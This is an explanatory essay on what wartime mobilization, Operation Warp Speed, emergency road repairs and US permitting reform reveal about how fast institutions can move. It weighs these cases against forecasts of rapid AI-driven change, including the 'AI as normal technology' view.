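# Wartime Mobilization and Emergency Programs as Evidence of How Fast Institutions Can Move

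## What a fast emergency program can and cannot prove

Mobilization is the redirection of a country's labor, capital and law toward one urgent goal. The best-known example is the United States in the Second World War, when car makers switched to aircraft and tanks and the federal government ran the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs. Governments have run similar programs outside of war, most recently Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 American program for COVID-19 vaccines. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence now use these episodes as evidence of how fast factories, government offices, firms and households can change when they have every reason to hurry.

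Emergency programs are of interest because many forecasts have AI research accelerating enormously while laws, factories and daily life change at roughly their usual pace. Scott Alexander, one of the team behind the scenario AI 2027, writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) of a data center full of superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person, "in a world which is otherwise unchanged". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains why a forecaster might expect this. Faster technology does little to speed up human thought, conversation or learning, and many institutions keep rigid schedules, so people slow down relative to the technology. The paper compares the result to living through all the inventions of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

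Ordinary history does not settle whether the human pace of change is fixed or is just what people accept when nothing presses them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the usual precedent, electricity, which took decades to produce measurable productivity gains, but adds that people have taken up AI far faster. It finds the lack of economy-wide effects so far equally compatible with slow integration and with the early part of a "J-curve", in which firms reorganize first and gain later. There may also be no single human pace. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual AI scenarios for assuming a fairly uniform rollout, even though institutions in the United States, the European Union and China reward and restrain new technology in different ways.

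Emergencies are useful evidence because they make lack of will a less likely explanation for delay. If people badly wanted to move fast and still needed four years, something else probably slowed them down.

### Records and limits

Suppose a flood ruins a town's water supply and 5,000 households need filters. The council takes ten days to agree to pay for them. A local workshop delivers the first working filter thirty days later, and after another fifty days every household has one. The whole job takes ninety days, so such a job does not have to take a year. The town's program is an existence proof, meaning a case that shows a given speed is attainable.

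A fast program sets an upper bound on speed only if effort, resources and method were all close to the best possible. The town's ninety-day record alone doesn't show whether it could have finished in sixty. If the council met only on Tuesdays and the workshop ran a single shift, sixty days looks easy. If everybody worked around the clock, with money left over and the best engineers in the country planning the work, ninety may be close to the best that anyone could do.

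In symbols, let *v* be the speed of the completed program and *V* the highest speed possible for that task. Completion establishes that *V* ≥ *v*. The further claim that *V* is about equal to *v* needs separate evidence on each of the three conditions. (The words are easy to swap, since a ceiling on speed is a floor under duration.)

War comes closest to meeting the condition on effort but does much less to meet the other two. *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* (Harrison, 2026) names four foundations of a country's capacity to mobilize: economic strength, workforce, industrial capacity and political will. Any one of them can become the bottleneck. A government with unlimited will but too few machine tools will mobilize slowly, and we can't infer from this how fast a better-equipped country could move.

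Method is the hardest condition to check, because nobody has a list of the methods that people failed to think of. If the resin in the town's filters takes twenty days to cure, overtime won't shorten that time, but a different resin might. Most supposed limits on speed apply only to a particular method.

Careful writers sometimes move from showing that a speed is possible to treating it as the limit. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought on AI-run factories and robots that build more factories and robots, notes that fruit fly populations can double in days. It reasonably calls this a proof of concept for fast replication by creatures with brains, but then takes days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robot numbers could double. That follows only if evolution came close to the best possible design, and a note in the same essay, on human physical abilities,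 says it would be surprising if a blind search process had done so. The essay's own middle extrapolation from falling robot costs gives doubling times of a few hours, which is faster than that bound.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, collects production surges from the Second World War and the war in Ukraine and concludes that growth of that size is physically achievable. Denain and Rivière say the cases do not show whether faster growth was possible. They are also unsure whether the cases are optimistic or pessimistic as a guide to robots. A machine that could replace most manual labor might attract far more capital than any war did, but wartime governments could order whole industries to switch production.

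Comparing a record with other results can still suggest how close it is to the limit. Alexander, writing about persuasion rather than industry, gives the example of the sprinter Usain Bolt. If a law of nature capped running at 15 miles an hour, many athletes would bunch together at 15 and none would stand out. Bolt was far ahead of the field, which suggests that the record depends on how many people have run. The same reasoning applies to programs. Denain and Rivière put the construction of a new factory at six to nine months in the fastest Chinese cases and at two years or more in most Western countries, so two years cannot be a physical limit on building factories in general. If the fastest programs all took about the same time, that would suggest they were near a limit, but the evidence would be weaker than in athletics, because programs that answer to the same regulator or follow the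 same textbook will also take similar times.

An existence proof covers only the task in question. Applying the speed of bomber production to robots, or of vaccine development to law, is an argument by analogy, and it works only if the tasks are alike in whatever determined the speed. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ranks Operation Warp Speed with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, but cautions against applying the Warp Speed approach everywhere. The sample is also biased, because the programs everyone cites are the ones that worked, and crash programs that failed rarely become models.

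### Measuring speed

Statements such as "a vaccine in under a year" run together stretches of time with quite different causes. Three intervals separate them.

Decision time runs from recognition of the problem to a funded commitment to act, which took the council ten days. Build time runs from that commitment to the first working output, which took the town thirty days. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, though a strict count of build time would start earlier, when the company committed the money. Scale-up time runs from the first output to output large enough to matter, which took the town the remaining fifty days. How much output is enough depends on the goal. A few atomic bombs could change a war, but a vaccine program has to produce many doses before it makes a difference, so two programs with equal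 build times may need very different scale-up times.

The critical path determines how long each interval takes. *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, defines it as the longest-duration path through the sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest date a program can finish. In the workshop, someone must cut the mold, cast the housing, let the resin cure and test the filter, in that order. Printing the instruction leaflet is not on that path, so adding printers would not get the first filter finished sooner.

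Planners can shorten the path through concurrency, which means starting a later step before an earlier one has succeeded. The workshop might cast all 5,000 housings before the first filter passes its test, but it would have to scrap them if the test failed. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, traces the practice in American weapons programs from the depth charges of the First World War through the atomic bomb to the missiles of the late 1950s. The practice can fail, as it did when the US Army bought 146 DIVAD anti-aircraft guns, which had gone into production well before testing was complete, and then canceled the program in 1985.

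Glass compared 14 major weapons programs of the 1970s and found that concurrency, the degree to which a program's stages overlapped, explained only a couple of percentage points of the variation in schedule delay and about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. The schedule result doesn't show how much time concurrency saves, because it measures delay against each program's own plan. A highly concurrent program usually starts from a tighter plan, so it can miss its date and still finish sooner than it would have step by step. Glass proposed that the Defense Department also draw up step-by-step plans for comparison, since without them nobody could tell whether concurrency had saved time.

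Slack is the stock of idle workers, plant or materials that a program can use without taking them from something else, such as a closed cannery on the edge of the flooded town. FAS lists activating latent private capacity, in labor and manufacturing, among the methods for a program modeled on Warp Speed. Schedulers use the word differently, and GAO defines slack as the time an activity can slip before it delays the finish date. Idle resources matter more in the history of mobilization, because a country that starts with many of them can grow fast without giving up much.

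A veto point is a stage at which one actor can block or delay a decision. If the county health inspector must approve the filters before anyone may drink from them, that approval is a veto point, and it may add a day or a month.

### The main cases

| Case | Start | End | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US war production | September 1939 | August 1945 | Arm the United States and its allies |
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | August 1945 | Build an atomic bomb |
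| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | Early 2021 | Develop, test, produce and distribute COVID-19 vaccines |
| Bretton Woods and the United Nations | July 1944 | October 1945 | Found a postwar monetary order and a body to keep the peace |

Every start date in the table is debatable, and the choice affects the result. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) divides American war production into a "defense period" from September 1939 to December 1941 and a "war period" from then until August 1945. Counting from Pearl Harbor gives 44 months and leaves out the previous 27, when the country was arming but not yet fighting. The two conferences in the last row also followed earlier planning.

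What a fast program proves also depends on what it is compared with. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of AI computing power, credits Warp Speed with compressing a process that typically takes five to ten years into months. That comparison does not show how much of the usual time was necessary, or how much faster Warp Speed could have been.

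### Three readings of the record

One view is that most delay is a choice, and institutions could move at something like wartime speed far more often if people changed the rules and habits that slow them down. A second view is that some limits remain in any emergency, because cells need time to grow, concrete to cure, trainees to learn and voters to decide, and more money cannot remove that need. A third view treats wartime speed as a minimum, which AI could exceed by supplying skill and planning that wartime managers had to do without.

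All three can accept the dates in the table, but they disagree about what made those dates possible, starting with the role of prior preparation. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that a massively funded engineering project can bring a technology within reach once the key theoretical breakthroughs exist and the remaining questions are well formulated, as they were for nuclear weapons by 1942. If so, the Manhattan Project was fast partly because of decades of slower physics research, which a government cannot order on demand. A defender of the first view can reply that a state could also choose to prepare, by keeping plans and spare industrial capacity ready for future emergencies.

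The views also differ on waiting times, and the cause of the wait matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medicines, held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because its rules require at least 15 days' public notice. A legislature can shorten a notice period, but not the time an immune system takes to respond to a dose. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains in fields like drug development, where progress depends on expensive or slow experiments.

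Whether a speed counts as attainable depends partly on what a country gives up to reach it. A country that once moved fast by scrapping much of its output or suspending civil rights could in principle do so again, but voters may refuse, and it is hard to say whether such a refusal is a limit or a choice. Fast growth may also be temporary. Denain and Rivière note that war production grew massively for years and then dropped sharply as soon as the demand disappeared. Evidence of a temporary surge is not enough to support a forecast in which robot factories keep doubling for a decade.

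The last disagreement is over whether AI would remove the input that was scarce. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, takes the wartime switch of car companies to planes and tanks as a precedent for robot production. A commenter in a LessWrong thread on the piece argued that such human precedents, adjusted upward by perhaps five times, should count as the lower bound if superintelligence directs every stage. Denain and Rivière deliberately exclude that possibility and assume ordinary human engineers, managers and workers throughout. The commenter's inference holds if intelligence was the scarce input on the critical path. In the flooded town, a far cleverer council would save at most ten days unless it found another resin, because the current one would still take twenty days.

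## The view that delay is a choice

People who hold this view point out that engineers, officials and builders who take fifteen years over a project in ordinary times can finish a similar one in months when a government suspends the usual approvals because of a war or disaster. They argue that the workers' abilities are the same in both cases, so the rules must account for the difference. Because a legislature can change those rules, they consider ordinary delay a policy, even if nobody voted for it as such.

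Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, keeps a list of ambitious projects that people finished quickly. One wartime entry is Marinship, a shipyard on San Francisco Bay. The Bechtel company received a government telegram on March 2, 1942, picked a site the next day and presented its proposal in Washington on March 9. Officials approved the proposal ten minutes into the presentation, and the yard completed its first ship 190 days later. Work on the site started two weeks late so that the 42 families living there could move out.

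Collison sets some older projects beside recent ones:

| Project | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marinship's first ship | Government telegram, 1942 | Ship complete, 1942 | 197 |
| The Pentagon | Construction starts, 1941 | Construction ends, 1943 | 491 |
| Paris–Lyon high-speed railway | Government approves plan, 1976 | Line opens, 1981 | 1,975 |
| Van Ness bus lane, San Francisco | City proposes lane, 2001 | Lane opens, 2022 | about 7,600 |
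| California high-speed rail, first phase | State forms an authority, 1996 | Estimated completion, 2033 | about 13,000 |

The durations are measured from different starting points. The Pentagon figure excludes decision time, while the California figure includes the years the state spent deciding. Using the same starting point would shrink the gaps, but it would hardly close one between five years and thirty-seven. Collison also observes that the physical projects on his list fall disproportionately before 1970. A list of fast projects can't show how many slow ones the 1940s produced, so this is more a reason to look for a change around 1970 than proof of one.

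### Vetocracy

One explanation Collison suggests comes from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (*The American Interest*, 2013) calls the United States a vetocracy, a system in which so many actors can block a decision that an electoral majority struggles to act. Fukuyama's plainest example is the budget, which takes longer in the United States than in Britain for no physical reason. In Britain the Treasury draws it up and the House of Commons accepts or rejects it in one vote, usually within a week or two. In the United States the budget spends months in committees while congressional leaders strike deals with individual members.

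Courts add further veto points, because a group that loses in Congress can now continue the fight in court. Fukuyama borrows the legal scholar Robert Kagan's term "adversarial legalism" for the American habit of settling in court what Swedish or Japanese officials would settle by quiet consultation. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws and relied heavily on private lawsuits to enforce them. Such cases rose from under a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 a year by the late 1990s.

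Kagan's example is Oakland Harbor, which the port planned in the 1970s to dredge for a new class of container ship. The work needed approval from agencies including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Army Corps of Engineers, two federal bodies responsible for wildlife and fisheries, and their Californian counterparts. Opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud, and there was no final plan until 1994.

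Lawyers usually defend this kind of procedure by saying that it makes agencies legitimate and stops private interests from capturing them. In the abstract of his law review article *The Procedure Fetish*, Nicholas Bagley (2019) calls this defense "overdrawn and harmful" and says that procedural rules may worsen the problems they aim to fix. He opens a post on the blog Notice & Comment by saying that Republican lawmakers who want less regulation keep proposing more procedure because they know it will hamper agencies. He asks why his friends on the left, who want effective agencies, defend it too.

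According to an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the argument has since spread among liberals. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's *Abundance* (2025) blames shortages of housing and clean energy partly on rules that liberals wrote. Marc Dunkelman's *Why Nothing Works* (2025) traces the trouble to reformers who once built up government power and later worked to restrain it. Few of these writers want to abolish regulation. Fukuyama would prefer stronger agencies, and he grants that lawsuits gave power to groups that had none, beginning with African Americans.

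### How approvals add up

The dispute centers on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from about 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), the law covers more than 100,000 federal actions a year, including permits for private projects.

When an agency expects a project to have significant effects, it must write an environmental impact statement. It publishes a notice of intent, studies the effects and a reasonable range of alternatives, releases a draft, collects public comments and publishes a final version. It must then wait at least 30 days before signing the record of decision, which commits it to a course. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a delay in any of them delays the project. If several agencies share authority, the project waits for the slowest, and if one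 demands a change, the others may have to revisit their own analyses. Opponents can then sue, and have had up to six years to do so. A judge who finds the analysis inadequate can order more of it or halt the work.

Nearly all of this is decision time. It passes before anyone pours concrete.

The threat of a lawsuit can also lengthen a review that nobody ever challenges. Suppose, with invented figures, that six more months of study would cut an agency's chance of losing in court from 30 percent to 10 percent, and that a loss would set the project back four years. The extra study saves 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 months on average and costs six, so a sensible official orders it. More study pays whenever

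Δ*p* × *D* > Δ*t*,

where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of losing, *D* is the delay that a loss would cause and Δ*t* is the time the study takes. Officials can't know in advance which projects will end up in court, so they also write the longer statement for many that never would have.

The Supreme Court described the same effect in a 2025 decision, saying that intrusive rulings had led "litigation-averse agencies" to take ever more time and write ever longer statements (quoted in Mondaq, a legal news site). Some figures from the R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, fit this account. Agencies that spent longer preparing their documents won more often in court, and fast agencies such as the Forest Service were 1.4 times as likely as others to be sued. But this is only a correlation, and the Forest Service approves logging, which would attract opponents however long its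 documents were.

### How long the reviews take

People in this debate often cite four and a half years as the average time to complete an environmental impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality (2018), the White House office that oversees NEPA, reported this mean for 1,161 statements, measured from notice of intent to record of decision. The median was lower, at 3.6 years, because a few very long reviews pull up the mean.

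The council's later report, *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), covers 1,903 statements and measures time to the final statement instead of the record of decision. On that measure, the median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. The share that took two years or less rose from 24 to 41 percent. No war or disaster suspended the law in those five years, so the fall is good evidence that the earlier statements did not have to take as long as they did.

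Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 statements within a year, while 15 took 13 to 14 years. The fast ones are not a fair standard for the rest, since a land management plan within one agency's control is simpler than a pipeline that needs several agencies' permits. The council does not identify what caused the long reviews. Its figures also exclude unfinished reviews, some of which may turn out to be the slowest.

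Critics of the vetocracy argument reply that all this concerns a small part of what government does. About 99 percent of NEPA reviews take one of two shorter forms. The longer of these is the environmental assessment, and those that the Transportation Department both started and finished between 2021 and 2023 took an average of 9.6 months. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends regulation, concludes that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay over the whole life of a project.

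The Council on Environmental Quality gives this reply some support. A review may pause because the applicant has changed the project or money has run out, and agencies have not consistently recorded these pauses. After the final statement, agencies took a median of 2.8 months to sign the record of decision, although the required wait is 30 days, so something other than the waiting rule must account for the other two months or so.

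If funding and staffing cause much of the delay, then the writers on vetocracy are wrong about the cause. But a legislature also decides how many reviewers to hire, so this objection weakens the claim about vetoes more than the broader claim that delay is a choice. Delay from a design change may not be a choice, because engineers sometimes need another year.

### What the extra money bought

Projects from different decades are hard to compare because few are alike. Interstate highways are fairly similar, since every state had to build them to federal standards. In *Infrastructure Costs* (2021), Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow matched each state's spending on new interstates from 1956 onward to the miles it opened. Cost is only an indirect guide to time, but their study is the most careful attempt to find out what changed around 1970.

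Real spending per mile more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s. *Can America Reduce Highway Spending?*, a companion paper by the same two economists, estimates that a mile cost roughly $8.75 million from 1956 to 1969 and $25 million by the 1980s, in 2016 dollars. Judging by terrain and similar measures, the increase did not happen simply because states left the hardest miles until last. The prices of labor and materials also changed little. Rising incomes and home values statistically account for about half of the increase, and adding the number of court cases per person that mention "land use" brings the share to 65 percent.

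Brooks and Liscow found no significant relationship between a state's income and its spending per mile before 1970, but found that richer states spent more afterward. They propose that this happened because of the rise of "citizen voice", meaning the laws, court doctrines and social movements that gave citizens new ways to press their demands on government. They call the evidence suggestive, and it is no stronger than that, because many other things changed in America around 1970.

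Interstate 696 in suburban Detroit is an example of such demands. The state built one leg in the 1960s with little resistance. A later leg, finished in the 1980s at three times the cost, would have split a largely Jewish community, and residents fought it for decades, partly with lawsuits under the new statutes. The state sank the whole leg below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it, lined most of it with noise walls, added footpaths and hired a rabbi as a consultant.

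Brooks and Liscow doubt that legal fees and paperwork account for much of the rise in cost. Most of the increase probably went into concessions like these. Taking away the residents' right to sue would have saved money and probably years, but it would have left them with an open highway through the middle of their community. Brooks and Liscow can't tell whether the extra spending was worth it. They say it may reflect harms that builders used to ignore, or the greater influence of people with money and lawyers.

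Protecting residents does not seem to require spending as much as the United States does. In the limited foreign data available, no country in any period spent as much per mile as the United States did in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, and costs elsewhere showed no upward trend. France opened its Paris–Lyon line less than five and a half years after approving the plan. Fukuyama's explanation is that European ministries have the authority to hear objections and then decide, and that voters hold them to account at the next election. If he is right, a country can choose a faster review process and still consider objections.

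Whether the United States has an infrastructure cost problem depends on the measure. In *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe found that interstate spending per vehicle mile traveled fell by 10 percent between 1984 and 2008, even as the price of new lane miles more than doubled. New construction is what matters for the question of speed. Federal officials in the 1950s expected to complete the network by 1970, but construction took more than forty years, although 85 percent of the miles opened in the 1960s and 1970s.

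### Twelve days on Interstate 95

In June 2023 a fire brought down a section of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Experts told Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, that it would take months to get traffic moving. The state reopened six lanes in 12 days.

Shapiro gives his account in an op-ed that the Pennsylvania Governor's Office republished as *Governor Shapiro Highlights Lessons From I-95 Collapse* (2023). He signed a disaster declaration within 24 hours. It waived some bureaucratic requirements, which he doesn't name, and the state rushed the remaining permits through. The declaration also made $7 million of state money available immediately, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. The state's transportation secretary practically lived in a trailer on the site and made decisions there, and more than 200 people worked around the clock.

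A repair is much easier than a new road. Pennsylvania already had the land and the route, so planners had no alternatives to compare and no families to move. Drivers wanted the highway back, and hardly anybody had a reason to sue. The engineering was also simple. In PBS's *Stretch of I-95 in Philadelphia reopens 12 days after overpass collapse* (2023), Michael Chajes, a civil engineer who took no part in the work, compared it to filling a sandbox. Crews put up retaining walls and filled the gap with a lightweight material made from recycled glass, rather than building a bridge. The permanent repairs took almost a year, according to *After Reopening I-95 in Just 12 Days*, a release from PennDOT, the state transportation department.

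The state also did more than waive rules. *Temp fix of I-95 opening in warp speed* (Axios, 2023) describes a similar case in Atlanta. Georgia simplified procurement and offered the contractor millions of dollars to finish early, and a collapsed bridge on Interstate 85 was rebuilt in 43 days instead of the expected three to six months. Emergencies bring money and the attention of senior people along with the waivers, so we can't tell from them how much time the waivers saved. That attention is also hard to scale, because Pennsylvania has only one transportation secretary and he can't be on site at every construction project in the state.

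Shapiro concedes that most projects would not qualify for a disaster declaration. His better evidence that delay is a choice comes from changes he made to routine permitting without an emergency. In his first month in office he ordered a catalog of the 2,400 permits, certificates and licenses that Pennsylvania issues and set a time limit for each. By his account, some waits fell by as much as 94 percent, and an initial corporate license that once took up to eight weeks now takes two days. These are a politician's figures about his own record, and they concern paperwork more than construction.

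### Changing the law

A 2023 federal statute set a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements, though agencies may extend it. In early 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality found that it was too soon to measure the deadline's effect.

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in a case about a proposed railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. Courts must give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, and an agency need not study the effects of upstream and downstream projects that are separate in time or place from the project under review. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a "legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak" that hindered construction. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but, according to SCOTUSblog, faulted the majority in a separate opinion for relying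 on policy considerations.

Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County*. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, report that courts have extended the ruling's principles to the shorter environmental assessments. Agencies won 92 percent of the 13 appeals decided after the ruling in 2025, according to the National Association of Environmental Professionals. They had also won every federal appeal decided in 2026 by the time Danko (2026) compiled *Recent U.S. Case Law*.

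Win rates don't measure how long projects take, and nobody has yet shown that the ruling speeds them up. It should reduce Δ*p* in the inequality above, since an agency that already expects to win gains little from another six months of study. But officials have to trust the new standard before they write shorter statements, and a typical review takes more than two years. Goldberg (2026), in *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later*, adds that cautious businesses have left the ruling largely untested. Dobkin (2025), in *NEPA Narrowed*, expects the ruling to shift litigation risk toward state and local law, so projects would still face a veto point there.

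Congress went further after the November 2026 elections. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 to 33, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. The House then passed it by 249 to 176 and sent it to President Trump, who had urged its approval. According to Mint's *What's in the Landmark Permitting Bill Heading to Trump's Desk*, agencies would have to finish full reviews in two years and smaller assessments in one. Opponents would have 150 days to file a NEPA suit instead of six years, and courts could no longer issue injunctions or cancel permits. That last change would reduce *D*, the delay from losing, and so further weaken the motive for defensive study.

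The Natural Resources Defense Council opposed the bill but estimated that, under it, transmission lines that once took a decade or more could take half the time. This is a forecast, but the group had no reason to exaggerate the bill's benefits.

The objections were mostly about who would be harmed. Environmental groups argued that communities would find it harder to challenge energy projects, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*. Hindustan Times' *US Senate passes bill to speed up, energy infrastructure projects* reports that Native American groups feared for their cultural sites. These communities and Native American groups are in the same position as the Detroit residents, and a court can do much less for them if it cannot stop a project.

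Fukuyama had thought Americans were unlikely to get stronger ways of forcing decisions without a systemic crisis. The bill is some evidence against his view, since rising electricity prices and anger over data centers were enough to get it through Congress. But Congress was slow to make that choice. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, one of the bill's negotiators, said the problem had festered for at least a decade. During that time, an official in charge of a single project had to follow the old rules, even though Congress could have changed them.

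## The view that some limits survive any emergency

People who hold this view can accept nearly every complaint about American permitting. They argue that even if a government repealed every rule and paid every bill, some waiting would remain and would limit how fast the whole program could move.

Suppose a program takes ten years, with four years of unavoidable waiting and six years of work that people could do faster. If they work twice as fast, the program takes seven years. If they work ten times as fast, it takes 4.6 years. Even if the work took no time, the program would still take four years, so the greatest possible speedup is a factor of 2.5.

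Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would bring limited gains because part of any computation has to run in sequence. If a share *p* of the original time can go *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

As *k* grows without limit, *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*). In the example *p* is 0.6, which gives 2.5.

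The formula assumes that the waiting and the work come one after the other. If planners could do all the work while they waited, the program would take six years even if nobody worked faster. The four-year wait would still set a minimum, but only if it is unavoidable, which we can't learn from the formula.

### What extra money buys

Many delays have no fixed minimum but become more and more expensive to shorten. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, by the business school professors Dierickx and Cool (1989), gives the standard account. In it, an American visitor asks a British lord how to grow a lawn like his. The visitor is happy to pay for the soil, seed and watering, but learns that he must also keep caring for the lawn for five centuries.

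They call the problem time-compression diseconomies, meaning that spending at twice the rate for half as long produces less than spending at the normal rate for the full period. They argue that a student would learn less in a one-year MBA than in a two-year one, even if the school doubled everything except the time, and that crash research programs are typically less effective than slower ones with the same total budget.

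A simple formula (not theirs) illustrates how this raises the total cost. Suppose a program builds up knowledge *K* = √*s* × *T*, where *s* is the rate of spending and *T* is the time. Doubling *s* and halving *T* yields only 71 percent as much knowledge. Gaining the same knowledge in half the time requires four times the rate of spending, which doubles the total cost. Finishing in a tenth of the time costs ten times as much. Under this formula a rich enough government can buy any speed, so diseconomies of this kind, unlike Amdahl's law, set no upper limit on speed. They matter most when money or skilled people are scarce.

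Extra staff can even slow a project down. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the system, and the people already doing the work have to teach them. A larger team also needs more coordination. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a team of 20 has 190.

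Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying. His law does not apply to work like picking cotton, which people can divide up without talking to each other. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later simulated software projects and found that adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later.

There is also evidence that ordinary projects are often slower than they need to be, even on cost grounds. Hawk and Pacheco‐de‐Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)economies*, studied 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. They estimate that finishing a month sooner would have saved an average of $6.3 million per project, and found time-compression diseconomies in only 12 percent of the projects. This is good evidence for the view that delay is a choice, at least for modest changes of pace. It is less informative about crash programs, because a company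 that would save money by finishing a month early might still lose a great deal by finishing in half the time.

### Kinds of waiting

Waits have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Kind of wait | Example | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process | Concrete gaining strength | Steam curing, or parts cast in advance |
| Biological observation | Two years of dosing in a standard rat cancer study | An early sign that predicts the result |
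| Experiments in sequence | A trial whose result shapes the next trial | Testing several candidates at once |
| Trust and consent | Customers learning whether a supplier is honest | A guarantee from somebody they already trust |
| Organizational learning | A factory's first months with an unfamiliar product | Bringing in a team that has made it before |

Money can shorten a series of experiments even when it can't shorten any single one. Suppose each drug trial takes four years and each candidate has a 20 percent chance of working. A laboratory that tests one candidate at a time will need five rounds on average, or 20 years, to find one that works. If it tests ten at a time, the chance that at least one works in each round is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, and the average wait falls to about four and a half years. But this assumes the candidates fail independently. If they all rest on the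 same mistaken idea, testing ten is not much better than testing one.

Trust is harder to classify, because no law of nature fixes how long it takes to build, but nobody can order it either. Dierickx and Cool quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that if you have to buy trust, you already have some doubts about what you've bought. Consent can come quickly, as it often does at the start of a war, but a government can't count on that for every project it considers urgent.

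Organizational learning is slow partly because firms can't buy everything they need. They can hire workers, but Dierickx and Cool argue that workers learn the skills specific to a firm by working there. Sometimes even a successful firm can't say exactly why it succeeded, which makes its success very hard to copy.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known application of this view to AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects on the economy to take decades. They distinguish the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the adoption and diffusion of those products through the economy, and argue that speed limits apply at every stage.

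In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if AI systems keep improving rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside those systems, where an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernize it is obvious.

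They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

People who sell AI have made similar observations. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that even if AI development stopped at once, the technology would go on to have much more economic impact than it had so far, according to Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). The Indian Express's *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow" that month. Both men would profit from faster adoption, so they had little reason to understate it. But firms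 were adopting AI under ordinary commercial pressure, so their slow pace is weak evidence of how fast they could move in an emergency.

Narayanan has since made an argument much like Amdahl's law. After Anthropic published figures in September 2026 on how much of its own research AI performs, he replied that people can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, but are left with the work between tasks, which is hard to describe but still essential. He says that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet release software only moderately faster. If the work between tasks originally took a tenth of the time, automating the rest could never make a team more than ten times faster. The argument is weakest in assuming that people will keep doing that tenth. The bottleneck is partly a choice, since Narayanan thinks people should keep this work in order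 to stay in control.

AI research may also face its own delays. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the results of the last one, which would make AI development a sequence of slow experiments. Recent evidence from one company suggests otherwise. The evaluation group METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, as *Iron Makes Iron* reports. Skeptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself in a closed loop.

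Many of the obstacles Kapoor and Narayanan describe are rules. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, begin with the regulations on who may practice law, which a legislature could repeal. A government could also act faster by emergency decree, but Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), consider that a drawback because the normal process keeps restrictions on liberty accountable to voters. They are therefore partly predicting how fast institutions will move and partly advising how fast they should.

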